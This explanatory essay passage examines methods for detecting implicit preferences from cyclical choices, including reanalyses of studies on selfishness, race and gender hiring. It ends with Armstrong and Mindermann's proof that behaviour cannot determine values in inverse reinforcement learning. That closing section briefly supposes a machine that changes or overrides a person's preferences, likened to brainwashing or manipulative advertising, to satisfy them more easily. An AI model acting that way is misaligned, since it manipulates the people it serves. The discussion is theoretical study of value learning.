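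The problem is worse if the experiment doesn't let him express indifference. If he tosses a coin in each mixed choice, he picks the man both times a quarter of the time, which completes an apparently strict figure 8. He never produces the opposite figure 8 or a square cycle, because he always picks the woman in direct choices. Comparing the frequencies of these patterns therefore won't reveal that he is choosing at random. Repeating the mixed choices would, since he should pick the man only about half the time, whereas a manager who implicitly prefers men should pick him more often.

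Inattention can also reverse a preference when we treat two attributes as one. Cunningham and de Quidt discuss a model by Cubitt, McDonald and Read in which people give less weight to each attribute when more attributes differ, but treat money separately. For example, a person might choose between a gift now and the same gift later with some money as compensation. The delay counts 3 units against waiting and the money counts 2 units for it, so they take the gift now. If one gift is instead a pen and the other is chocolates, which they like equally, more attributes differ and the weight of the delay falls by half. The delay now counts only 1.5 units against waiting and the money still counts 2 units for it, so they prefer to wait.

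These choices form a figure 8, and the method would find an implicit preference for waiting with compensation, even though the person has only stopped paying full attention to the delay. Cunningham and de Quidt point out that this model can't produce strict cycles over attributes that don't involve money. But the method has a similar weakness with any attribute that combines two features, such as a degree and work experience, if one feature loses more weight than the other.

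Ratings offer less protection than choices. If the manager pays less attention to gender when the degrees differ, the woman's wage falls and the man's rises, even if the woman always stays ahead. These are parallel scissors, from which the method infers an implicit preference for men. As with evaluability, only a reversal would show that more than a change in attention was involved.

### Slips

The theorem treats every choice as deliberate, but people often give a different answer when asked the same question again. A manager with no implicit preferences might rank the woman with the PhD first, then the man with the PhD, the woman with the MBA and the man with the MBA. This ranking produces three of the four choices in the figure 8. If he chooses against his ranking one time in ten, he makes all four about 7% of the time (0.1 × 0.9³). He produces the opposite figure 8 less than 0.1% of the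 time and a square cycle about 1.6% of the time.

A researcher who saw these frequencies in a large group might conclude that many managers implicitly prefer men. The 7% is probably too high, because the manager has to slip by picking his least favourite candidate over his favourite, which should be the rarest mistake. But even this mistake is fairly easy to make when the candidates are nearly balanced. Cunningham and de Quidt compare their data with simulated people who answer at random, but ruling out random answers doesn't rule out occasional slips by people with consistent rankings.

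Repeating the questions helps distinguish slips from cyclical preferences. If slips are independent, this manager shows the figure 8 twice in a row about 0.5% of the time, while someone who really has the cyclical preferences and slips equally often does so 43% of the time. Researchers who study gambles use similar reasoning in true-and-error models, which estimate preferences and error rates together. In *Risky decision making*, Birnbaum, Navarro-Martinez and colleagues apply one to gambles where they suspected people might choose in cycles.

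Observing repeated choices isn't enough to reveal a preference if slips tend to go in one direction. Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Netzer (2018), in *Time Will Tell*, point out that without assumptions about noise, even the option a person chooses most often may not be the one they prefer. For example, suppose a manager values a man 0.2 units more than a woman on average, but his impressions shift by 0.5 units in the woman's favour four times out of five and by 2 units in the man's favour one time in five. The shifts average out to zero, yet he picks the woman 80% of the time.

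Response times can expose this. People generally decide faster when one option seems much better than the other. This manager's rare choices of the man come from a gap of 2.2 units, and his choices of the woman from a gap of only 0.3, so he should pick the man unusually quickly. If he doesn't, we can rule out this explanation. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues prove that someone who chooses x with probability p, which is more than one half, must like x at least as much as y if

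F_y(t) ≤ p/(1 − p) × F_x(t) for every time t

where F_x(t) is the proportion of choices of x that the person makes within time t, and F_y(t) is the same for y. In other words, however early we stop the clock, the person has chosen x at least as often as y. The result needs no assumption about the shape of the noise, only that larger differences in value produce faster decisions.

According to *Time is Knowledge* (2024), economists traditionally ignored response times but have begun to use them to study willingness to pay, the strength of preferences and happiness. *Identifying Nontransitive Preferences* (Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Garagnani, 2024) extends the 2018 result to people whose preferences may be cyclical. If response times reveal a preference for A over B, B over C and C over A, no combination of consistent preferences and noise can explain the cycle.

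They apply this to two existing datasets of repeated choices between lotteries. As a rough first check, they call a decision fast if its average response time is below the person's median. In one dataset, participants' majority choices violated transitivity in about 20 of 95 possible cycles on average, and every decision was fast in 54% of those violations. In the other, participants' choices did so in about 47 of 306 possible cycles, and every decision was fast in 90% of the violations. Using the formal test, they also find a substantial number of cycles that noise can't explain.

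This is good evidence for real cycles, but not for figure 8s. The most common cycles came from people who accepted a series of small trade-offs, such as slightly less money for a slightly better chance of winning, and then reversed them all in one large trade, which is possible only when the attributes have many values.

It is also unclear how well the link between speed and preference holds for someone who feels conflicted. A manager who strongly prefers the man might still hesitate to pick him because it feels wrong. The test would count that hesitation as evidence that the manager prefers the woman.

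### Order effects

To find a cycle in one person's choices, a researcher has to ask several related questions, and earlier answers can influence later ones. Suppose a manager cares only about balance, so he alternates between hiring a woman and hiring a man. If he faces the four choices in the order of the cycle, he picks the woman, the man, the woman, then the man, which forms a figure 8 even though he has no preference between men and women. Randomising the order solves this particular problem because it makes this figure 8 and its opposite equally likely. If he always starts with a woman, each results from a sixth of the possible orders.

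Memory can also hide an implicit preference. Someone who remembers picking the woman may want to look consistent, and Cunningham and de Quidt (2016) note that earlier choices set precedents for a person who is signalling to others. Memory also weakens the case for repeating questions, because a slip that someone remembers and repeats looks like a preference.

Cunningham and de Quidt recommend spreading the choices over time, putting unrelated questions between them, or otherwise making earlier answers harder to remember. Participants might also guess what the researcher hopes to find, though Cunningham and de Quidt report that studies that deliberately changed these guesses have mostly found modest effects.

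### Pooled choices and changing tastes

Researchers can avoid order effects by asking each person only one question, but then they have to infer a cycle from different people's choices. As in the earlier example of three groups with different rankings, two thirds of people can prefer A to B, a different two thirds B to C, and another two thirds C to A, without anyone having cyclical preferences.

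Two thirds is also the limit for three options, because someone with a consistent ranking can make at most two of the three choices in a cycle. If 70% of people make each choice, the average is 2.1 choices per person. People who cycle make all three and everyone else makes at most two, so at least 10% of people must cycle. For a figure 8 the limit is three quarters, so if 80% of people make each choice, at least 20% must cycle.

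The same limits apply to one person whose tastes change. Someone who switches evenly between the three groups' rankings from day to day chooses A over B, B over C and C over A two thirds of the time each. An older test, weak stochastic transitivity, would count this as a violation, because it requires that someone who usually chooses A over B and B over C also chooses A over C at least half the time. Many researchers now use the triangle inequality instead:

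P(A over B) + P(B over C) − P(A over C) ≤ 1

Since P(A over C) is 1 minus P(C over A), this is the same as requiring the three proportions in the cycle to add up to no more than 2.

Ordinary slips can't push consistent people over these limits. A consistent person goes against the cycle only when choosing between their favourite and least favourite options, where a slip should be least likely. Slips in the other choices lower the total by at least as much as slips in this one raise it. A figure 8 that exceeds three quarters is therefore strong evidence against both noise and differences in taste, provided the sample is large enough. But it doesn't rule out learning from the options. The people who cycled among the fictitious sound systems exceeded the two-thirds limit individually, and McKenzie and colleagues can explain their choices without cyclical preferences.

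## What studies have found

Psychologists tested the idea behind dilution long before Cunningham and de Quidt formalised it. In an experiment published in 1979 by Snyder and colleagues, people chose between two places to watch a film, one of them beside a disabled person. They avoided the disabled person more often when the two places showed different films than when both showed the same one. With different films, they could explain the choice as a preference for one of the films.

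This is the hiring example with films in place of degrees, but it doesn't show that anybody chose in a cycle. Cunningham and de Quidt point out that people with different but consistent preferences could have produced Snyder's proportions. For example, suppose 40 people out of 100 always avoid the disabled person. The other 60 slightly prefer the disabled person's company but care more about the film, and half of them prefer each film. All 60 sit with the disabled person when the films are the same, but only 30 do when the films differ, because the other 30 follow the film they prefer. The majority choice therefore reverses even though each person has a stable ranking.

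In *When Performance Trumps Gender Bias*, Bohnet, van Geen and Bazerman (2015) found that evaluators relied more on individual performance when they saw two job candidates together, and more on gender stereotypes when they saw one alone. An implicit gender preference would produce this result, since it has the most influence when candidates are evaluated separately. But evaluability would produce it too, if performance is easier to judge beside someone else's. The finding gives employers a reason to compare candidates side by side, but it doesn't show whether any evaluator had two conflicting attitudes to gender.

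### Risk as an excuse for keeping the money

Cunningham and de Quidt looked for cycles in data from *Excusing Selfishness in Charitable Giving* (2016), by the economist Christine Exley, because her participants had each made both direct and mixed choices. They chose between sure payments and lotteries, each of which benefited either themselves or a charity. In one of her two experiments, another participant replaced the charity. Participants accepted more risk when the lottery paid them and the sure payment went to the charity than when both options had the same beneficiary. They accepted less risk when the lottery paid the charity and the sure payment went to them.

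Exley first asked each participant a calibration question to find the smallest payment to charity, $X, that they would choose over $10 for themselves. She then offered some lotteries that paid $10 to the participant and others that paid $X to the charity, each with one of seven probabilities of paying out, between 5% and 95%. Participants compared each lottery with a list of rising sure payments to themselves and another list of sure payments to charity. The sure payment at which they switched away from the lottery shows how much they valued it.

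Suppose a participant's X is $16. With a 50% chance of winning, she switches from her own lottery to a sure payment to herself at $4.50. Cunningham and de Quidt scale the charity's payments up by 1.6, which gives four options that should be nearly balanced:

| Beneficiary | Safe option | Risky option |
|---|---|---|
| Herself | $4.50 | 50% chance of $10 |
| Charity | $7.20 | 50% chance of $16 |

The two attributes are now who benefits and whether the payment is safe. Suppose she makes these four choices:

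- $4.50 for herself over her own lottery,
- the charity's lottery over $7.20 for the charity,
- her own lottery over $7.20 for the charity,
- $4.50 for herself over the charity's lottery.

These choices are consistent. An openly selfish person could rank $4.50 for herself first, then her own lottery, then the charity's lottery, and last $7.20 for the charity.

The cycle appears only with a fifth choice, between $7.20 for the charity and $4.50 for the participant, which Exley didn't ask her to make. Cunningham and de Quidt infer her answer from the calibration question, where she took $16 for charity over $10 for herself. They assume that she would choose the charity whenever its payment is 1.6 times her own, an assumption Exley's analysis also relies on. Adding this choice creates two right triangles. One shows that she implicitly prefers either keeping the money or risk, and the other shows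 that she implicitly prefers either keeping the money or safety, so she must implicitly prefer keeping the money.

The evidence of implicit selfishness therefore depends on an assumed choice that nobody observed, and the assumption could easily fail for small amounts. Someone who gives up $10 so that a charity gets $16 may not bother to give up 50 cents so that it gets 80 cents. The data also cannot show the opposite preference, implicit generosity, because the calibration supplies only a choice in the charity's favour.

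Implicit preferences about risk can be inferred without the imputed choice. If a participant picks the lottery whenever both options have the same beneficiary, and the safe payment whenever the beneficiaries differ, her choices form a figure 8 that shows an implicit preference for safety. The reverse pattern shows an implicit preference for risk.

Cunningham and de Quidt analysed 86 participants at seven probabilities each, or 602 opportunities to show a cycle.

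| Implicit preference | Share of opportunities with a cycle | 95% confidence interval | Share if answers were random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keeping the money | 18.1% | 13.9% to 23.3% | 8.3% |
| Safety | 10.3% | 7.3% to 14.4% | 8.3% |
| Risk | 4.8% | 3.2% to 7.3% | 8.3% |

The last column comes from their simulation of people who switch at random points on each list. Such people show a selfish cycle 8.3% of the time, rather than the 6.3% (one in 16) that four independent coin tosses would give, because the four choices are not independent. The method sets the safe payments by the participant's switching point on one list, where she chose between a lottery for herself and sure payments to herself. It then checks whether she switched earlier or later on the other three lists. A selfish cycle requires her to have switched earlier on one particular list and later on the other two. With random switching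 points, the first list has the second-earliest switch a quarter of the time, and the required list is the earlier one in a third of those cases, which gives one in twelve.

This benchmark is also reasonable for people who are only slightly erratic. If the calibration works, someone without implicit preferences should switch at the same relative point on all four lists, so small random errors will determine the order.

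Selfish cycles are more than twice as common as they would be if people answered at random. Safe cycles are about as common as random answers would produce, but they outnumber risky cycles by two to one. That gap is unlikely to be chance (p = .009), so something systematic is probably affecting the answers. Still, I wouldn't treat a single safe cycle as evidence about the person who made it.

The same problem affects the result that 51% of participants are implicitly selfish. Cunningham and de Quidt counted a participant as implicitly selfish if they produced at least one selfish cycle in seven attempts. Someone who answered at random would meet that standard 46% of the time, since 1 − (11/12)⁷ = 0.46.

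Repeated selfish cycles are better evidence. Of the 44 people in the group, 33 showed two or more, whereas we would expect nine or ten of the 86 people to do so if they answered at random. But all seven attempts use the same calibration answer. If our participant says $16 when the charity would really have to receive $20 for her to give up $10, the charity's payments will be too small throughout, and she will tend to look selfish at every probability. Exley left out people whose calibration answers were inconsistent or ran off the end of the list. That doesn't catch a plausible mistake, but asking the calibration question several times would.

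For risk, 26 people showed only safe cycles, 13 only risky ones, 8 both and 39 neither. Only 11 of the 26 and 4 of the 13 had more than one cycle, and Cunningham and de Quidt suggest that individuals' implicit risk preferences may be weak.

### Race and welfare awards

Cunningham and de Quidt's other reanalysis uses ratings from an experiment by the political scientist Christopher DeSante (2013), who showed a representative sample of Americans two welfare applications side by side. Participants could divide up to $1,500 between the applicants, and any money left over would go towards reducing the government's deficit. The names Latoya and Keisha signalled Black applicants, and Laurie and Emily signalled white ones. For about half of the 753 participants, the forms also described one applicant's work ethic as excellent and the other's as poor.

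Each participant saw one pair, so the analysis compares averages across people. It makes six comparisons, called scissors, of how much one kind of applicant was awarded when paired with a Black applicant and when paired with a white applicant. In five of the six, the applicant got more when paired with a white applicant. Only one of these differences was statistically significant by itself, but the average difference was $34 (p < .01). A joint test of whether all six differences were zero gave a weaker result (p = .08).

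The pattern is easiest to see where the forms didn't mention work ethic. These are the average awards implied by Cunningham and de Quidt's estimates:

| Pair | Black applicant | White applicant | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| One Black, one white | $595 | $551 | $44 in favour of Black applicants |
| Both of the same race | $559 | $586 | $27 in favour of white applicants |

The gap shifted by $71 in white applicants' favour when race changed from different to shared (p = .02). When the forms did describe work ethic, the estimated shift was $66 (p = .08).

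As with the judge's sentences, the $71 indicates an implicit preference for white applicants only if Dominance holds, which here means that race has more influence when the two applicants are of the same race. If race has less influence in that case, the same $71 would indicate an implicit preference for Black applicants.

Even if Dominance holds, people can exaggerate a sincere preference in their ratings, like the manager who likes women and wants to seem to like them even more. The $27 lead for white applicants in same-race pairs is evidence against that explanation, but it is small and may well be due to chance, since the standard error of the $71 shift is $30.

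The names may also have signalled social class as well as race, so the implicit preference could concern class. In addition, 31% of participants awarded the full $1,500, so they couldn't give more to one applicant without taking from the other. Cunningham and de Quidt expect this limit to make an implicit preference harder to detect, because it restricts awards most when both applicants belong to the favoured group.

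The researchers also looked for an implicit preference about work ethic. The gap between applicants with excellent and poor work ethic narrowed by an estimated $47 when work ethic had more influence. This could mean participants were implicitly lenient about poor work ethic, but a change this size could easily be due to chance (p = .18).

### A hiring experiment designed for the method

Both reanalyses had to adapt the method to data that other researchers had collected for other purposes. In *Explicit and Implicit Belief-Based Gender Discrimination* (2024; published in *Management Science* in 2025), Barron, Ditlmann and colleagues designed a hiring experiment around the method.

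The researchers first had 80 people take a general knowledge quiz, a word search and a logic test. Another 240 people, mostly students in Berlin, then acted as employers. Each employer chose between two candidates and earned €6 for hiring the one who had done better on the logic test. The CVs gave each candidate's gender and could show a certificate for finishing in the top 30% on the knowledge quiz or the word search. Candidates gained nothing from being hired and never learned the outcome, so an employer who disliked women had no reason to turn them down, and any discrimination had to come from beliefs about who was better at logic.

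Each employer made nine decisions:

| Decision | Number | Candidates |
|---|---|---|
| Mixed | 1 | A man and a woman with different certificates |
| Gender only | 2 | A man and a woman with the same certificate |
| Certificate only | 2 | Two men or two women with different certificates |
| Unequal | 4 | A man and a woman, only one of whom has a certificate |

Employers always made the mixed decision first. For about half of them, the woman had the word certificate and the man had the knowledge certificate, and for the rest this was reversed. Barron and colleagues didn't give anyone both versions, because the repetition would have drawn attention to gender.

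After each decision, the employer could express indifference by selling the choice for €0.10 and having the candidate picked at random. Selling pays only if the employer thinks the chance of having picked the better candidate is below 51.7%, so even a slight preference is reason enough to keep the choice.

Employers hired the man 57% of the time when the certificates were the same and 58% when they differed, if each sold choice is counted as half for the man and half for the woman. Yet men and women had almost identical average scores, and a randomly drawn woman had a 53% chance of beating a randomly drawn man. When only one candidate had a certificate, employers hired that candidate 75% to 85% of the time, with no significant gender bias. Seeing candidates side by side therefore did not prevent discrimination when neither was clearly better qualified, which limits the advice employers might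 take from Bohnet and colleagues.

Barron and colleagues show that the average rates of 57% and 58% could occur if no employer switched when the attributes were mixed, or if 77% of them did. The average can stay almost the same even when many employers switch, because switches towards men and switches towards women can cancel out.

### Who switched, and whether it was noise

Barron and colleagues looked for employers who chose the woman in both gender-only decisions and kept at least one of those choices, and found 31, or 13% of the sample. If these employers preferred women in general, they should have tended to hire the woman in the mixed decision too. Instead, 20 of the 31 hired the man, about the same proportion as among employers who had chosen men in both gender-only decisions.

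Nobody could complete a figure 8, because that takes two mixed choices and each employer made only one. But the group's choices can be used to estimate how many would have. When the man had the knowledge certificate, 62.5% of this group hired him (10 of 16). When he had the word certificate, 66.7% did (10 of 15). These percentages add up to 129.2%, so if the two subgroups are alike, at least 29.2% of the group would hire the man in both versions, and at most 62.5% would. That is between 4% and 8% of all 240 employers.

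The estimate of how many employers implicitly discriminate against women is based on 31 people. The test of whether the lower bound exceeds zero gives p = .052. Under a stricter definition, which counts only employers who kept both of their choices of a woman, 14 of 20 hired the man in the mixed decision (p = .033).

As placebo checks, Barron and colleagues also used the same procedure to look for implicit discrimination against men, the word certificate and the knowledge certificate, and found none. They conclude that noise is very unlikely to explain the main result.

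These checks rule out employers who choose purely at random, but not employers who waver while leaning towards men. Suppose an employer picks the man 60% of the time in every decision, whatever the certificates. She will pick the woman in both gender-only decisions 16% of the time, and even then there is a 60% chance that she hired the man in the mixed decision. A group of such employers would produce a lower bound of 20% without any change of attitude. The placebo check for discrimination against men would correctly detect nothing, because these employers hire the woman only 40% of the time. The certificate checks would also detect nothing, as long as employers have steadier opinions about certificates than about gender.

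The gender-only decisions look much like this. Of the 169 employers who kept at least one of the two choices, 62 had picked the man twice, 31 the woman twice, and 76 one of each. If every employer had picked the man with a probability of 59% each time, independently, we would expect about 59, 28 and 82. So picking a woman twice may reveal little about an employer's lasting attitude. The stricter definition offers some reassurance, because those employers twice turned down money to keep their choice of a woman, though only ten cents.

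Another possibility is that employers who had hired a man first wanted to balance their record by hiring a woman next. The order of the later decisions provides a partial check. The lower bound was 31.0% among employers who chose and kept the woman in the first gender-only decision they faced, and 21.8% among those who did so in the second. Barron and colleagues accept that balancing may have played some part.

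Barron and colleagues also used the certificate-only decisions to look for right triangles. For example, an employer might choose a man with a knowledge certificate over a woman with a word certificate, but favour the word certificate when both candidates are women, and not favour the man when both candidates have knowledge certificates. If implicit preferences can only be about gender, this pattern shows one for men. They found such triangles in 9.6% of the sample. This is higher than the main test's upper bound of 8% because it includes employers who were indifferent in the gender-only decisions as well as those who favoured women. However, a triangle takes only three choices, so a single mistaken choice can easily complete one, and the placebo checks don't cover this test.

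### Changing what the certificates are worth

Right after the mixed decision, employers stated for each certificate how much they would pay, up to €1, to replace a randomly drawn candidate with one who had it. They valued the word certificate about 9 cents more, relative to the knowledge certificate, if the man had just held it (p = .067).

Barron and colleagues think employers justified choosing the man by persuading themselves that his certificate mattered more. Earlier experiments suggest the same thing. Norton and colleagues (2004) found that male participants gave more weight to whichever qualification the male candidate had, and Uhlmann and Cohen (2005) found that evaluators redefined what made a good candidate to favour the gender stereotypically associated with the job.

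But we would also expect a certificate's apparent worth to change if people learn from the options, which is the main rival explanation to implicit preferences. An employer who thinks men are better at logic could take the man's certificate as a sign of logical ability. The design gave her no good reason to, since the researchers decided which certificate each candidate had, but people may draw such inferences anyway.

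The differences between employers don't clearly support the excuse explanation. The shift was largest, at 23 cents, among employers who openly chose men in the gender-only decisions and so least needed an excuse. Among those who chose women in those decisions, it was 12 cents and not distinguishable from zero. Barron and colleagues suggest that even the first group may not have been fully aware of their bias when they made the mixed decision, which came before the others. That could be true, but it makes the link between the excuse and the change in behaviour harder to test.

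### Prevalence, stability and prediction

These results can't be combined into a general rate of implicit preferences. The 18% in Exley's data is a share of opportunities, the 4% to 8% in the hiring experiment is a share of people, and the $71 in DeSante's data is a shift in an average, which doesn't show how many participants had the preference. Barron and colleagues think implicit discrimination is probably more common outside the laboratory, because the employers in their experiment were young, highly educated and anonymous. That is plausible if people are hiding a bias from others, but anonymity should matter much less to someone who is following a private rule or has an unconscious association.

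A preference should also persist, but none of these studies asked the same people the same questions on another day. Exley's study comes closest, because it repeated its questions at seven probabilities. Cunningham and de Quidt tested whether everyone in her data could have had the same chance of showing each cycle at a given probability. If so, about 6% of people should have shown no cycles, but 20% showed none, so some people are more prone to cycles than others (p < .001). The evidence that people also differ in which kind of cycle they show is weaker (p = .065). This second difference matters more for the method, because being prone to cycles could just mean being careless.

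There is a little evidence on whether implicit preferences predict behavior in other tasks. Exley's participants also did a "moral wiggle room" task, which let them avoid finding out whether a choice that benefited them would hurt somebody else. About 11% of people with no detected implicit preference took advantage of this. The estimated rate was 17 percentage points higher for people with selfish cycles and 23 points higher for people with safe ones, but neither difference is significant at the 5% level. The link with selfishness makes sense, since both tasks offer an excuse to act selfishly. The link with safety is harder to interpret because safe cycles are no more common than random answers would produce.

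Cunningham and de Quidt argue that attaching preferences to attributes lets researchers predict choices between new options. These studies mostly haven't tested that claim. To test it directly, researchers could find people who show a figure 8 with one pair of degrees, then check weeks later whether they show it with degrees they haven't seen more often than people who showed none the first time.

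## Why behaviour alone cannot determine values

Even if researchers could predict every choice the hiring manager would ever make, they couldn't deduce what he values from those choices alone. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) prove in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that, without assumptions about how a person turns values into actions, the person's complete behaviour fits every possible reward function.

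### Ordinary ambiguity and the deeper kind

Inverse reinforcement learning is ambiguous even when people always act optimally. Armstrong and Mindermann borrow two categories from Amin and Singh to describe this.

Representational ambiguity affects only the numbers used to represent a person's preferences. If a commuter's reward is 2 for taking the bus and 1 for taking the train, then 20 and 10 would explain her behaviour equally well, and so would 7 and 6. This is harmless because all three versions rank her options the same way.

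Experimental ambiguity arises when a learner sees someone's behaviour in too few situations. If the bus is always faster, a commuter who takes it every day may like buses or may only want to arrive early. A learner can find out which by watching her on a day when the train is faster. This ambiguity disappears if the learner sees optimal behaviour in a wide enough range of environments.

But suppose the commuter might make mistakes. She takes the bus on a day when the train is faster. Perhaps she likes buses, or perhaps she wants to arrive early and misread the timetable. Watching her for another week may not help, because she could misread the timetable every day. The learner has to infer both what she wants and how well she pursues it, and many combinations of the two can produce the same behaviour.

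### Policies, planners and compatible pairs

Armstrong and Mindermann describe a person using three objects:

- The **policy**, π, is the action the person takes in each possible state of the world.
- The **reward function**, R, gives every action in every state a value between −1 and 1.
- The **planner**, p, turns any reward function into a policy. It contains all of the person's skills, biases and errors.

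A planner and a reward function form a compatible pair if together they produce the person's policy, that is, if p(R) = π. Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the learner knows the whole policy, including what the person would do in situations that never arise, and knows how the world responds to every action. So any remaining uncertainty can't be due to a shortage of observations.

Their first theorem is that for every policy π and every reward function, there is a planner that makes the two compatible. The proof uses a planner that produces π whatever reward function it receives. A person with this planner would behave the same way whether they loved money, hated it or cared only about something unrelated. So knowing the whole policy doesn't rule out any reward function.

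This "indifferent planner" is an absurd description of a human, but less absurd planners cause the same problem, as a small example shows.

### Two buttons and a switch

The example simplifies one from Armstrong's *Humans can be assigned any values whatsoever* (2017). An agent can press button A or button B, and somebody else controls a switch. The agent's entire policy is to press A while the switch is off and B while it is on.

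| What the agent values | Its planner | What the switch does |
|---|---|---|
| Pressing A | Picks the best action when the switch is off and the worst when it is on | Overrides the agent |
| Pressing B | Picks the worst action when the switch is off and the best when it is on | Frees the agent from a constraint |
| Pressing A when the switch is off and B when it is on | Always picks the best action | Changes what the agent enjoys |
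| Pressing B when the switch is off and A when it is on | Always picks the worst action | Changes what the agent enjoys |
| Nothing | Presses A when the switch is off and B when it is on, whatever the rewards | Changes behaviour only |

Armstrong compares the switch in the first row to coercive brain surgery, and the switch in the second row to a release from annoying social obligations. All five rows predict the same button presses.

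We can count the possibilities if we ignore ties and the sizes of the rewards. The agent prefers A or B in each of two states, which makes four reward functions, and there are also four policies. A planner assigns a policy to each reward function, so there are 4⁴ = 256 planners and 4 × 256 = 1,024 pairs of a planner and a reward function. For any one reward function, 64 planners produce the observed policy, because they can assign any policy to each of the other three. Observing the agent therefore eliminates three quarters of the pairs but leaves 64 planners for each reward function. Someone who initially thought all the pairs were equally likely would learn nothing about what the agent values.

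The difference between the rows matters once a machine controls the switch. Suppose the machine is designed to satisfy the agent, and B is much easier to press than A. Turning the switch on is a kindness if it changes what the agent enjoys, but closer to brainwashing if it overrides the agent. Armstrong and Mindermann give manipulative advertising as a mild real-world example, since a naive system could show people such ads and infer from their purchases that they really like the product.

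### How badly a machine could do

Regret measures how much a machine loses by acting on the wrong reward function. It is the total reward of the best possible policy minus the total reward of the policy the machine follows, both measured by what the person really values. Armstrong and Mindermann apply a result by Everitt and colleagues (2017). Whatever policy π the machine follows,

max over R of Reg(π, R) ≥ ½ × max over π′ and R of Reg(π′, R)

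There is always some reward function for which the machine's regret is at least half the worst regret any policy could have in that environment.

The half comes from comparing a reward function with its negative. Suppose R is the reward function with the largest gap between its best and worst policies, and call that gap M. If the person's reward function is R, the machine's regret is the distance between its policy and the best one. If the person's reward function is −R, the worst policy under R becomes the best, so the regret is the distance from that policy instead. The two distances add up to M, so at least one of them is M/2 or more.

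Suppose a machine has to press button A or B on an agent's behalf without knowing which the agent prefers. The preferred button is worth 1 and the other −1. Pressing A gives a regret of 2 if the agent prefers B. Tossing a coin gives an expected regret of 1 whichever button the agent prefers, and no strategy has a better worst case.

This is a worst-case result. A learner that settles on a plausible reward function may do much better in practice, but its observations don't guarantee that. Its worst-case guarantee is no better than that of a machine that tosses a coin without ever having watched the agent.

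### Why preferring simple explanations does not help

Armstrong and Mindermann's main result is that treating simple planner-reward pairs as more probable from the start doesn't solve this problem. Scientists routinely face a similar problem, since infinitely many curves pass through any set of data points, and they get around it by preferring simple curves.

They measure complexity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces a full description of the pair, which is known as Kolmogorov complexity. They then consider three degenerate pairs that fit any policy:

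- The person values nothing, and the indifferent planner produces the behaviour anyway.
- The person gets a reward of 1 for whatever they actually do and 0 for anything else, and a greedy planner picks the action with the highest immediate reward. Every slip of the tongue was intended.
- The person gets −1 for whatever they actually do and 0 for anything else, and an anti-greedy planner picks the action with the lowest immediate reward. Everything the person does is a mistake.

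These pairs seem to ignore everything we know about people, but they are very simple, for the following reason:

1. Start with any compatible pair, such as the true one. Applying the planner to the reward function gives the policy, and a short program can do this.
2. Another short program can turn the policy into any of the degenerate pairs. For the greedy pair, the reward function only has to run the policy and return 1 if the action matches and 0 if it doesn't.
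3. Each degenerate pair is therefore at most slightly more complex than the pair we started with. Since we could have started with the simplest compatible pair, all three are close to the minimum.

If the true pair takes a million bits to write down and the conversion takes 500, a degenerate pair takes at most 1,000,500 bits and may take far fewer.

The same method produces a fourth pair, which is more worrying. It combines −R, the negative of the true reward function, with a planner that treats every reward function as the true planner would treat its negative. The two reversals cancel, so the pair produces the same behaviour as the true pair, and describing it takes only a few more bits. A machine that adopted it would have a detailed, well-organised model of the person's values with every sign reversed.

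### How much of this is proved

Armstrong and Mindermann don't prove all of their claims to the same standard.

| Claim | Status |
|---|---|
| Every reward function fits every policy | Proved |
| Some reward function gives at least half the maximum regret | Proved by Everitt and colleagues |
| The degenerate pairs are among the simplest | Proved for programming languages in which the conversions are short |
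| The reversed pair is about as simple as the true one | Proved under the same condition |
| The true pair is much more complex than the simplest | Conjecture |

Without the conjecture, the degenerate pairs might only tie with the true one. Armstrong and Mindermann argue for it on the grounds that a realistic planner has to contain a lot of detail. In one experiment, people's willingness to pay for goods shifted with the last digits of their social security numbers. A planner that reproduces this has to specify how large the effect is and why it is stronger for chocolate than for wine. People also disagree about what counts as irrational. Americans and Indians, for example, explain the same behaviour in systematically different ways. So a "reasonable" pair includes information about whoever is judging, and the policy doesn't contain that information. Armstrong and Mindermann add that people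 have looked for a simple theory of human rationality for thousands of years without finding one, though this is only mild evidence that none exists.

Even if the conjecture is false, the reversed pair remains a problem, because it is nearly as simple as the true pair, however simple the true pair is.

"Nearly" could still allow a large difference in probability, though. The usual way to turn complexity into probability halves the probability for every extra bit, so a degenerate or reversed pair that needs 20 more bits than the true one starts out about a million times less likely. Armstrong and Mindermann's proof allows such a gap because they treat two pairs as comparable if their complexities differ by no more than some constant.

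But which pair benefits from the gap depends on the programming language. Armstrong and Mindermann acknowledge that someone could design a language in which the true pair is a single character and every other pair is enormously long, but that language would give the right answer only because its designer already knew it. They therefore consider only languages in which the conversions are short, and note that what makes a language reasonable is a long-standing open problem. In ordinary languages, we have little reason to expect the true pair to be shorter than its reversal, because "pick the highest" and "pick the lowest" are equally long instructions.

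Other measures of simplicity have similar problems. Penalising slow programs counts against the greedy planner, which reruns the policy to check the reward of each action and so takes 50 times as long as the policy itself when there are 50 actions. But the penalty doesn't affect the indifferent planner, which runs the policy only once. Armstrong and Mindermann also sketch a way to speed up the greedy planner by letting it read the reward function's code and skip the repeated checks. Requiring the planner and the reward function to be about equally complex excludes all three degenerate pairs, but not a mixture that uses the indifferent planner in some situations and the greedy one in the rest.

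Physics has a similar ambiguity, but it matters less there. Physicists explain the history of the universe by its laws and its starting conditions, and they could in principle pack the whole history into either. A physicist who mainly wants predictions can tolerate several explanations that make the same predictions. The pairs compatible with a person's behaviour also make the same predictions, but they differ on which of the person's actions a machine should help with and which it should correct, and the reason for inferring values is to tell these actions apart.

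### Looking inside the head, or asking

Opposite motives can lead to the same choice, so we could also look at how a person arrives at it. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine a poker player, Alice, who has a very strong hand and has to call or fold against Bob, who is betting confidently. She calls. She may want money and have worked out from the cards that she will probably win, or she may want Bob, hope to flatter him by losing a big pot to him, and have concluded from his confidence that she will lose.

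If Alice were a computer program, we could read her code. One version estimates her chance of winning from the cards and calls if it is above one half. The other estimates it from Bob's behaviour and calls if it is below one half. Reading the code settles the matter only if the variable labelled as her chance of winning really represents that. Nobody has labelled the parts of a human brain, so to decide that some pattern of neurons is a belief about winning, rather than a hope or a fear, we would need a theory of what makes something a belief as well as a brain scan.

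We could also watch Alice when she knows what Bob is holding. In practice this would probably convince us. But we would be assuming that she wants the same thing in both games and is competent enough to get it when she can see all the cards.

It is easier to ask people what they want than to infer it from their choices. Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022), in *When Choices Are Mistakes*, gave participants a financial incentive to report which rules of consistency they wanted their decisions to satisfy. Participants then chose between lotteries, and if their choices broke a rule they had endorsed, they could revise them. Many changed their choices to fit the rule. This is good evidence that they regarded the original choices as mistakes, which the choices alone couldn't have provided.

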